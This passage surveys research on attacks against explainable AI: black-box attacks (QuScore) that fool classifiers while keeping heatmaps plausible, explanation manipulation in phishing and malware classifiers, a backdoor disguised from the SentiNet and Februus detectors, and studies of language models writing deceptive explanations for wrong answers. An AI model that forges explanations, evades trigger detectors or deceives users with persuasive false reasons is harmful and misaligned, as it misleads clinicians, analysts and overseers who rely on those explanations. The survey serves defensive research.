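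Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, assume an attacker who can send pictures to a system and read the score for each class, but has no access to its explainer. Their attack, QuScore, starts on a substitute model that the attacker does control:

1. The attacker runs a white-box joint attack called AdvEdge on the substitute and its explainer. The attack looks for a wrong answer with a heatmap close to the original, and changes only the edges of shapes inside the highlighted area.
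2. This gives five altered versions of the picture, which the attacker sends to the target system. If the system misclassifies any of them, the attack is finished.
3. Otherwise, the attacker picks two versions at random and combines them. Each pixel of the new version comes with a probability of 70% from the version that did more to lower the true class's score, and otherwise from the other one. A mutation step also reverses the change at about one pixel in 10,000.
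4. The new version replaces the weaker of the two, and the process repeats until the system makes a mistake or the attacker has used 50,000 queries.

The researchers attacked four well-known networks, with CAM and gradient maps as explainers. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the attack changed the answer for 95% to 100% of pictures. It needed 158 to 480 queries on average, depending on the network and explainer. It always succeeded on two datasets of smaller pictures, averaging 53 to 170 queries.

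The median was five queries, which is the size of the starting group. For at least half of the pictures, a version made on the substitute therefore already fooled the target, and the genetic search played no part. The other pictures needed far more queries. In a test with an average of 438 queries and a median of five, the harder half must have averaged at least 870. A shorter paper by the same team, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), repeats two of these results with identical figures, so it is not an independent replication.

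#### What happens to the heatmap

To compare heatmaps, Abdukhamidov and colleagues used a threshold to mark pixels in each one. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of the marked areas and averaged it over several thresholds. A score of 1 means the maps are identical. The median scores were above 0.8, and above 0.9 for gradient maps. With CAM, the scores were less stable on two of the four networks.

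QuScore has no access to the target's explanation, so it cannot correct a wrong heatmap. It selects versions only by their class scores and counts an attack as successful when the answer is wrong, whatever the heatmap shows. Any similarity between the maps therefore carries over from the substitute. This seems to work well when both networks rely on similar parts of a picture, but the 95% to 100% success rates don't measure how often both the answer and the heatmap met the attacker's goal.

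The attacker probably has less control over the heatmap than with white-box access. The paper does not measure this loss, since it gives no similarity scores for AdvEdge on a model the attacker knows completely. A fair test would run both attacks on the same pictures and count how often each produces both a wrong answer and a sufficiently similar map.

The target networks also gave the wrong class a low average probability, between 0.41 and 0.58, although they had given the correct class more than 0.6 for every original picture. A dermatologist might hesitate if the system displayed "benign, 45%" beside a convincing heatmap. The researchers suggest that an attacker could aim for a higher score, but they did not test how many more queries this would take.

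QuScore is designed to preserve the explanation while causing any wrong prediction. To give a matching reason, an attacker would need to produce a particular wrong class and a heatmap that suits it, and both would have to transfer from the substitute model to the target. That is probably harder, because the attacker could no longer use whichever mistake is easiest to cause in the target. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) also attacks explanations with black-box access, but it keeps the predicted class, so it does not test this kind of attack either.

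### Phishing, malware and intrusion classifiers

Security software is a natural target for these attacks because its users expect opponents to try to deceive it. In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020), Kuppa and Le-Khac presented a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations and tested it on three security datasets. They report that it can mislead both the classifier and the explanation, or only the explanation. However, a misleading explanation does not necessarily support the wrong class.

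Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried to reproduce the version of the attack that changes only the explanation. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt the method from its description. The method learns from a small dataset what normal inputs and explanations look like, then searches for a small change that moves the explanation towards a target. They tested it on 50 samples from each of four datasets and counted an attack as successful if the answer stayed the same and the explanation came close to the target.

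The rebuilt attack succeeded on 8% of samples from a dataset of fraudulent online shops and on none from the phishing, intrusion and malware datasets. It took 1.9 to 22 hours per dataset. According to Mia and Pritom, the original paper reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on 1,000 malware samples. The difference may come from the method, the data or details missing from the description. Neither figure measures how often the attack changes both the answer and the explanation.

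Mia and Pritom tested five other attacks, all of which also leave the model's answer unchanged. Four of the six were meant to hide the influence of one sensitive feature, such as whether a website uses a secure connection. The other two were meant to move the whole explanation towards a target.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | A wrapper around the model that swaps some of its scores | The sensitive feature's importance fell to nearly zero in the phishing example |
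| Scaffolding | The model, so that it behaves differently when an explainer probes it | The feature dropped in the ranking or disappeared from the top |
| Makrut | The model's weights | The feature fell from first to third place in the intrusion data |
| Biased sampling | The background data that the explainer uses for comparison | The feature looked less important, most clearly with two of four explainers |
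| Data poisoning | The values of the input | The ranking of features hardly changed |
| Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack | The values of the input | 8% success on one dataset, none on three |

The attacks worked when the attacker controlled the model or the explainer's data, and mostly failed when she could only change the input. Similarly, Noppel and colleagues' backdoor produced the chosen list almost every time, while outsiders have weaker control. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because hiding one feature is easier than producing a complete explanation.

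Security data also restricts what an attacker can change. An image attack can make a pixel slightly darker, but the length of a web address must be a whole number. The rebuilt attack produced impossible values of this kind, and the data poisoning attack produced values far outside the normal range. The trigger for DREBIN avoided the problem because anyone can add an unused web address to an app.

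In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) study attacks that do change the model's answer. They ran five attacks, three of them black-box, on phishing and network intrusion classifiers, including some built from decision trees. To measure the effect on explanations, they introduced an index of how far the SHAP values move. SHAP explains a model's output by giving each feature a positive or negative share of it.

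SHAP values add up to the difference between the output for one input and the average output. Suppose the average phishing score is 0.5 and a phishing page scores 0.9, so its SHAP values total +0.4. If an attack lowers the score to 0.2, the values must total −0.3, and at least one feature now counts against phishing. An ordinary attack therefore gives the analyst some reason for "harmless" without extra effort, as it does with CAM. An index of how far the values moved does not measure whether that reason is sensible.

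### Attacks on systems in use

None of these studies documents an attack on a system in use. The researchers worked with existing datasets and with models they ran themselves, so their results show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has done it, or how often. To establish a case in a clinic, an investigator would have to show that

- the system gave a wrong answer;
- the explanation that the user saw supported that answer;
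- someone caused the error by altering the input, the model or the explainer.

An ordinary error can meet the first two conditions, so the investigator also needs evidence of tampering.

The wrong answer may also go unnoticed for a long time. A patient with a "benign" result might not return for months. A security analyst normally investigates alerts, and an app classified as goodware does not raise one, so she might read its explanation only if she had another reason to examine the app. This makes the attack harder to discover, but it also means that the matching reason may never have deceived anyone.

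The attack can also go unnoticed in overall error rates. The original DREBIN network caught 70% of malicious apps, and the altered one caught 81% of those without the trigger. Suppose 1,000 malicious apps arrive and ten contain the trigger. The original network would miss about 300. The altered network would miss those ten and about 188 others, or about 198 in total. Someone who counted only missed malware would think the system had improved. The altered network raised more false alarms (the share of flagged apps that were malicious fell from 66% to 57%), but a team could easily blame that on an ordinary update.

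An attacker may disguise a model's explanations to mislead investigators who check them for signs of an attack. Noppel and colleagues tested two tools that use heatmaps to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted part of a picture and pastes it onto clean pictures to see whether their classes change too. The highlighted part overlapped with the trigger by about 71% for an ordinary backdoor, but by less than 1% for the fully disguised one. Februus removes the highlighted part and fills the gap with harmless content. This reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time.

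The disguised backdoor in these tests preserved the original heatmap. Both tools examine only what the heatmap highlights, so a heatmap that matched the wrong answer should mislead them in the same way if it didn't highlight the trigger.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the explanation. To check whether someone altered the photograph, the clinic could compare the stored file with the camera's original or photograph the lesion again. To check the model, the vendor could compare its weights with a trusted copy. Both comparisons require the exact version in use at the time, which a later update may have overwritten. The clinic would also need a record of the explanation the dermatologist saw, because running a newer explainer on the same photograph could give a different one.

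Black-box attacks may leave traces in the system's logs, since hundreds of nearly identical pictures from one account would look odd. But QuScore needed only about five queries for at least half of its pictures, and a clinic might mistake those for repeated uploads. A backdoor needs no trial queries, but repetitive explanations may reveal it. In the DREBIN attack, apps with the trigger received almost the same ten reasons, whatever the app did. An analyst could notice this by comparing many explanations, but not from a single one.

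## Experiments on people shown explanations written to mislead

Researchers testing whether people believe misleading explanations have usually written the explanations themselves, without attacking a model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) did this with 205 people in *When AI Persuades*. They call a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer an adversarial explanation attack. The attacker they assume can change how the explanation presents the answer, for example by tampering with the system's prompt or intercepting its text, but cannot change the question, the model or the answer itself.

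### Exam questions with the wrong answer explained

Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that developers use to test language models. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. For each question, they saw the options, the AI's answer and an explanation, then rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating.

Llama 3.3, a language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it an answer, told it to assume that the answer was correct, and asked it to persuade the reader in two to five sentences. The explanations for wrong answers were class-consistent by design. A smaller model then estimated how much an ordinary reader would trust each explanation, and the researchers removed the weakest after checking them by hand.

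The explanations varied along four dimensions, which gives 126 possible combinations:

| Dimension | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A plain statement | What would change the answer, the most important features, an analogy or example, step-by-step reasoning, a statement of uncertainty, a different way of framing the question |
| Evidence | General knowledge | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs |
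| Tone | Neutral | Flattering, empathetic |
| Presentation | Plain text | Visual emphasis, such as bullet points, tables or emoji |

One sample question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answers "upward movement of the epiglottis", which is wrong because the epiglottis folds down. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway and cites a physiology textbook. The comparison is accurate, but it supports only the claim that the epiglottis is involved, not that it moves up. A reader who remembers only that much could easily miss the error.

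### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues measure the attack's success with the trust miscalibration gap. If $T(u,q,e)$ is the trust that user $u$ reports for question $q$ with explanation $e$, the gap for a combination of styles $s$ is

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))] - \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_B(q))]$$

Here $e_A$ is the explanation for a wrong answer, $e_B$ is the explanation for the right answer, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. A positive gap means people trust the wrong answer more than the right one. Even a gap of zero is bad for the user, since someone who fully trusted every right answer and no wrong answer would have a gap of −6.

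The table shows the results for the three main reasons that participants gave for their ratings.

| Reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer trials | Mean trust, wrong answer | Mean trust, right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .253), and the 95% confidence interval suggests that they trusted right answers at most 0.18 points more. Participants who relied on what they already knew distinguished much more clearly between right and wrong answers.

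These groups are not random, however, because participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a wrong answer about history would probably give prior knowledge as their reason, which removes that trial from the first row. In the trials that remain there, participants were more often unable to judge the answer, so similar ratings are less surprising. The option for the first row also covered explanations that participants found unconvincing, so an average of 4.53 could combine ratings of 6 from people who believed the explanation with ratings of 2 from people who did not.

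Across all trials, whatever reason the model gave, mean trust works out at about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones. Participants noticed some of the errors, but not nearly enough to protect them.

### Hard questions, citations and a neutral tone

Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the difficulty of each question. The next table gives mean trust by difficulty and by field.

| Questions | Wrong answer | Right answer | Gap |
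|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

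On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Fan and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in their own judgement as questions get harder and defer to the explanation. That would explain why trust in right and wrong answers converges, but not why participants trusted wrong answers more. Perhaps the right answer to a hard question often sounds less likely than a tempting wrong one.

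A comparison by difficulty may also partly reflect the mix of fields, which differed between right-answer and wrong-answer trials. Right answers made up 16% of the mathematics trials but 28% of those in biology, medicine and health.

The positive gap in medicine matters most for clinical practice, but the participants were students and online workers. Doctors would know more about the subject and have more at stake.

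Citations and statistics were the most consistently persuasive evidence. Participants trusted them more than general knowledge in nearly every field, and equations were about as persuasive as either in mathematics. A neutral tone worked better than flattery or empathy in most fields. Analogies and explanations based on important features helped in business, politics, law and mathematics, but made little difference in biology or the physical sciences. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication.

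Their ranking of complete combinations is less reliable. Step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis had the largest average gap, 0.91. But combinations with equations fill the ten lowest places and five of the ten highest. The researchers used equations only for mathematics and logic, which had 826 wrong-answer trials. Spread evenly over 126 combinations, that is about seven ratings each, so few that chance alone could produce large gaps in either direction.

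#### Who was easier to mislead

Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than right ones. The difference was 0.26 for those whose education ended with high school and 0.19 for those with some college. By age, the difference was only 0.14 among participants aged 18 to 24. It was largest, at 1.07, among those aged 65 or older, but there were only five of them.

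This pattern broadly agrees with Vadillo and colleagues' prediction that novices are easiest to deceive. However, a degree is only a rough sign of expertise, because it may be in a field unrelated to the question, such as a master's in history when the question is about the larynx.

Whether people who already trusted AI were easier to mislead depends on the measure. Fan and colleagues call them especially vulnerable because they rated wrong answers relatively highly. But participants who strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.61 and right ones 5.78, one of the largest gaps, so by that measure they were among the hardest to mislead. Their 185 trials probably came from only about five people.

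#### Trust over forty questions

Trust fell by about 0.005 points with each question, or 0.2 points over the whole survey. Participants had good reason to grow suspicious because three out of every four answers were wrong. A dermatologist would not have this reason for suspicion if an attacker altered only one photograph in a thousand.

The researchers also counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack and found that ratings were lower after longer runs of detections. After ten in a row, the next rating averaged about 2. They interpret this as a gradual loss of trust, but a participant who distrusted every answer from the start would produce the same pattern.

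### Trust preserved or trust raised

The researchers chose a wrong option and had a language model defend it, instead of attacking a classifier. This is a reasonable shortcut for a study of belief, because a user sees only the output and not how the attacker produced it. But it removes an obstacle that an attacker would face with a photograph. The altered picture of the lesion still shows a ragged border that contradicts "benign", whereas an exam question usually contains nothing that would let someone who does not know the subject recognize a wrong answer.

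A bigger limitation is that every answer came with an explanation. If participants would also have rated a wrong answer 4.4 without an explanation, the explanations added nothing to their trust. If they would have rated it 3.4, the explanations raised trust by a full point. The published ratings fit both cases equally well, so they show that people kept trusting wrong answers that came with explanations, but not that the explanations caused that trust.

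Comparisons between explanation styles give better evidence on whether wording affects trust. If participants trust an answer more when its explanation includes a citation, the wording has had an effect. This does not show that the weakest explanation earned more trust than no explanation would have.

The study also provides little evidence about how misleading explanations affect people's decisions. On the sample screen, participants rate how much they trust the explanation but do not give their own answer to the question. Someone might give the epiglottis explanation a 5 and still choose another option in an exam.

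### What a reason adds to a bare wrong label

A better test compares people who see only a wrong label with people who see the same label and a reason. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 589 people and a set of true and false news headlines.

Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise the rating. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the verdict alone or with an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". The researchers generated five explanations of each kind per headline, ranked them automatically and checked the best, so participants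 saw better explanations than the model typically produced.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled "true" | Belief rose by 0.71 | Belief rose by another 0.32 |
| True, labelled "false" | Belief fell by 1.72 | Belief fell by another 0.72 |

In both rows, the explanation added a little under half the effect of the label alone. Most of the effect therefore came from the label, which supports the suspicion that many people would accept a wrong answer without any reason. The totals are only rough, because they add coefficients from a regression in which the truth of the headline, the explanation and the deception interact.

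The researchers also distinguished logically valid explanations, which would prove the verdict if true, from invalid ones, which only appear to support it. For example, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by writing that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced a bus tour for a different campaign. This explanation is invalid because the headline could be false even if the tour had been announced.

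When a deceptive explanation was invalid, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower (p = .02). For true headlines, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant. Of the comparisons in these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a reason persuades people more when it supports the wrong answer. The result suggests that it does, and that an attacker gains by giving a reason that fits the wrong class instead of one that only looks normal.

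Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason could be that honest explanations have less room to change ratings. If someone already rates a false headline at 2, an honest explanation can lower that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three.

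When shown a deceptive explanation, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than other people did. But in the exam experiment, participants who relied on prior knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two results are compatible, because feeling knowledgeable about politics is different from knowing the answer to a particular question. Participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to question a first impression, were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations.

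*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the study. It has 1,192 participants because it includes people who judged trivia. Its figures for headlines are identical, so it is not an independent replication. At least one trivia item looks faulty. The researchers list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treat the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

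### A misleading description of a whole model

An explanation can also mislead people about how a model works in general. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 pieces of information a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the information the students preferred.

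They described this model with sets of if-then rules. They measured a description's quality by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model make the same prediction. A description can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about the cause of the predictions. If postcode matched race exactly, rules based on postcode would reproduce every prediction of a model based on race.

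In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three descriptions, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First description | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
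| Second description | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third description | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, so the differences came from the description. Leaving out race and gender had by far the largest effect, and the students' reasons confirm that they looked for these two features. They trusted the model despite a warning that the descriptions showed only correlations. Another six students could ask for different descriptions of the model, including ones of how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

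The groups had only about ten students each, so 9.1% is probably one person out of eleven. The effect is still too large to dismiss as chance. However, the students judged whether to trust the model as a whole, and none judged an individual wrong prediction. No group judged the model without a description, so the students' baseline trust is unknown.

The result suggests that an attacker could also use explanations to get a faulty model approved. For example, a vendor could persuade a clinic to approve a faulty lesion classifier with a description that mentions borders and colours, before any dermatologist sees a diagnosis.

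### From an altered picture to a person's decision

Unlike the experiments described above, those in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) began with altered inputs, though their purpose was to test whether explanations help people, not to forge explanations. The researchers used projected gradient descent to make a standard image classifier mislabel photographs. They then showed participants each altered photograph with its wrong label, the classifier's confidence score and, in most groups, an explanation. Participants judged whether the labels were correct for both altered and unaltered photographs, without being told which were which.

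The researchers allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With weaker attacks, the classifier labelled most of the pictures correctly again after JPEG compression. The researchers assumed that participants would not notice traces of the attack, but did not test this.

There were 320 lay participants, about half of whom judged everyday photographs while the rest judged dog breeds. One group for each task saw only the label and the confidence score. The others also saw one of these:

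- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which looks for the small part of a picture that most supports the label
- a heatmap of the most noticeable object, which ignores the classifier
- the three nearest training pictures of the predicted class, as in Vadillo and colleagues' prototype explanations

#### Everyday objects

For altered photographs of everyday things, explanations helped people catch the attack or at least did no harm. People who saw the nearest training pictures rejected the wrong label 75% of the time, about four percentage points more often than those who saw only the confidence score. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the lorikeets in the training pictures had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

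#### Dog breeds

For altered photographs of dogs, the explanations tended to make people accept the wrong label. The group shown only the confidence score did best. The nearest training pictures often showed a breed that most people could not tell from the real one, and the heatmaps highlighted a general area of the dog's body that could belong to many breeds.

The size of the effect is harder to determine. Across altered and unaltered dog photographs, people were right 61.7% of the time when shown only the confidence score and 57.2% when shown the nearest training pictures. If the training pictures made no difference to accuracy on unaltered photographs, the whole 4.5-point drop would come from the altered ones, which made up a third of the set. Accuracy on those would then have dropped by about 13 points.

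This is a weak form of explanation-consistent misclassification. An attacker caused the wrong label, and the explanation supported it by showing training pictures from the predicted class that looked like the dog in the photograph. People accepted the label more often with the explanation than without it. But the attacker did not choose the explanation, which matched the wrong label because the two breeds looked alike, as with the white dog that Vadillo and colleagues relabelled as another breed while keeping its heatmap.

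The "no explanation" group is also an imperfect baseline. Before each photograph, every participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training pictures from it. The group given only a confidence score therefore still had some examples to compare, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

Eleven machine-learning researchers repeated the task with everyday photographs. They rejected the wrong labels on altered pictures 73% of the time when shown the nearest training pictures and 70% when shown Grad-CAM, about as often as the lay participants did. Knowing how the explanations work apparently gave them little advantage in deciding whether to believe one.

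#### When the attacker chooses the explanation

With everyday photographs, unmanipulated examples of the wrong class looked wrong, which was a problem for the attacker. An attacker could avoid this with a joint attack that also makes the explanation show more convincing examples. Vadillo and colleagues did this for the Labrador that their classifier mistook for a Doberman.

Nguyen and colleagues' method could measure how much this helps an attacker by comparing how often people accept the label "Doberman" alone and beside the chosen pictures. If more people accepted it with the pictures, the forged reason would have made the wrong answer more convincing. If acceptance stayed the same, the forgery would at most have hidden the warning that an honest explanation gives.

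## Experiments on people who meet ordinary AI mistakes with explanations

Researchers who study how people use AI advice often compare a wrong answer shown alone with the same wrong answer shown with a reason. These experiments don't involve an attacker. The mistakes either come from a real model or are built into a simulated one by the researchers. The researchers usually want to know whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. The results also suggest how much an attacker might gain by adding a reason to a wrong answer.

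### The same wrong answer with and without a reason

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

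The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They deleted the explanation to make the version without one, so both versions gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how people responded to wrong answers.

| Response to a wrong answer | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, no sources shown | 78.2% | 82.8% |
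| Accepted it, sources shown | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7), no sources | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7), no sources | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question, no sources | 65.3% | 27.6% |

With 308 judgements in each cell, the 4.6-point difference in the first row could be due to chance. Across the first two rows, though, explanations raised average acceptance from about 73% to 80%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

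The explanations also made people about half a point more confident on average, as Vadillo and colleagues had expected. That average includes the minority who rejected Theta's answer, so it isn't an exact measure of people's confidence in the wrong answer.

Most people accepted the wrong answer even when the AI gave no reason, partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants had answered correctly. Many people would therefore have chosen the wrong answer without the AI.

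Explanations do not always increase overreliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI in the review tasks and gave a one- or two-sentence argument in the logic task. The researchers took the arguments for correct options from a preparation book and wrote those for wrong options themselves.

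When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate than the control group on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge those book reviews correctly on their own. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes and start to ignore it. In a sample of comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions.

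However, the control group received the same feedback, so this does not explain why the highlights helped. Perhaps some highlights revealed that the AI had misread the review. One participant became cautious because the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times". The result also depends on only the eight book reviews that the AI got wrong.

### Reasons that expose the mistake

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions in which explanations help people catch errors. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

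In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort of checking the AI's answer. In a large maze, following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. A small maze is easy to solve anyway, so the line saves hardly any work.

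A simple formula expresses the idea. Suppose a person expects the AI to be wrong with probability $p$ and would lose $V$ by accepting a wrong answer. Suppose also that checking costs effort worth $c$ and always reveals the error. Checking is then worthwhile if

$$pV > c$$

Later experiments separately varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the benefit of doing so. To make checking harder, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, people who saw the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

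The researchers varied the benefit by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. A participant who expects one answer in five to be wrong and never checks loses an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus, as the formula predicts.

The researchers also made the error as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but this suggests that people do not follow an AI when they can see it is wrong.

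#### Written reasons that contradict the answer

Written explanations can also expose a model's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims under one of five conditions, with only 16 people in each. The table divides the results by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78% of claims.

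| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, 65% of judgements agreed with its verdict, compared with 51% when people saw only the claim. This 14-point increase combines the effects of the verdict and the reason, because no group saw the verdict alone.

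People who rejected a wrong verdict most often said they did so because the explanation contradicted it (about 41% of the reasons given). For example, ChatGPT's verdict on a claim about where a man had died and been buried was "false", but its explanation gave details that confirmed the claim. This corresponds to case A.3 in Vadillo and colleagues' framework, in which a wrong answer comes with a reason that fits the true class. The participants' comments support the prediction that readers take such a contradiction as a warning, at least when the reason is written out.

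Kim and colleagues found a similar effect. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, for instance, the country's share of South America's population was given as over two thirds, but the figures were about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not create the contradictions deliberately, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

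Showing arguments for both sides also helped Si and colleagues' participants when ChatGPT was wrong, but it made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Based on the percentages in the table, showing two arguments gives higher overall accuracy than showing one only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. A clinic would be unlikely to use a classifier that was wrong so often, although it might still accept lower accuracy on ordinary cases to catch rare but serious errors.

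### Clinicians and misleading heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

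Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI's predictions alone or with heatmaps over the X-rays. An ordinary model made the predictions for three patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for three others. One biased model predicted that pneumonia was likely in anyone aged 80 or over. This bias resembles a backdoor with a natural trigger, although the researchers meant to imitate a fault in the training data.

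| AI shown | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, prediction alone | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

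According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have warned the clinicians. In the same article, Jabbour suggests that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone would have to realise that the model was inferring the patient's age, and that age was a poor reason for the diagnosis.

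The argument that a matching reason removes a check depends on odd heatmaps making people suspicious, as a heatmap over bare skin was supposed to do for the dermatologist in the lesion example. If odd heatmaps rarely do this, an attacker gains less by replacing them with sensible ones. A sensible heatmap could still make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, but no group in this experiment saw a wrong prediction with a sensible heatmap.

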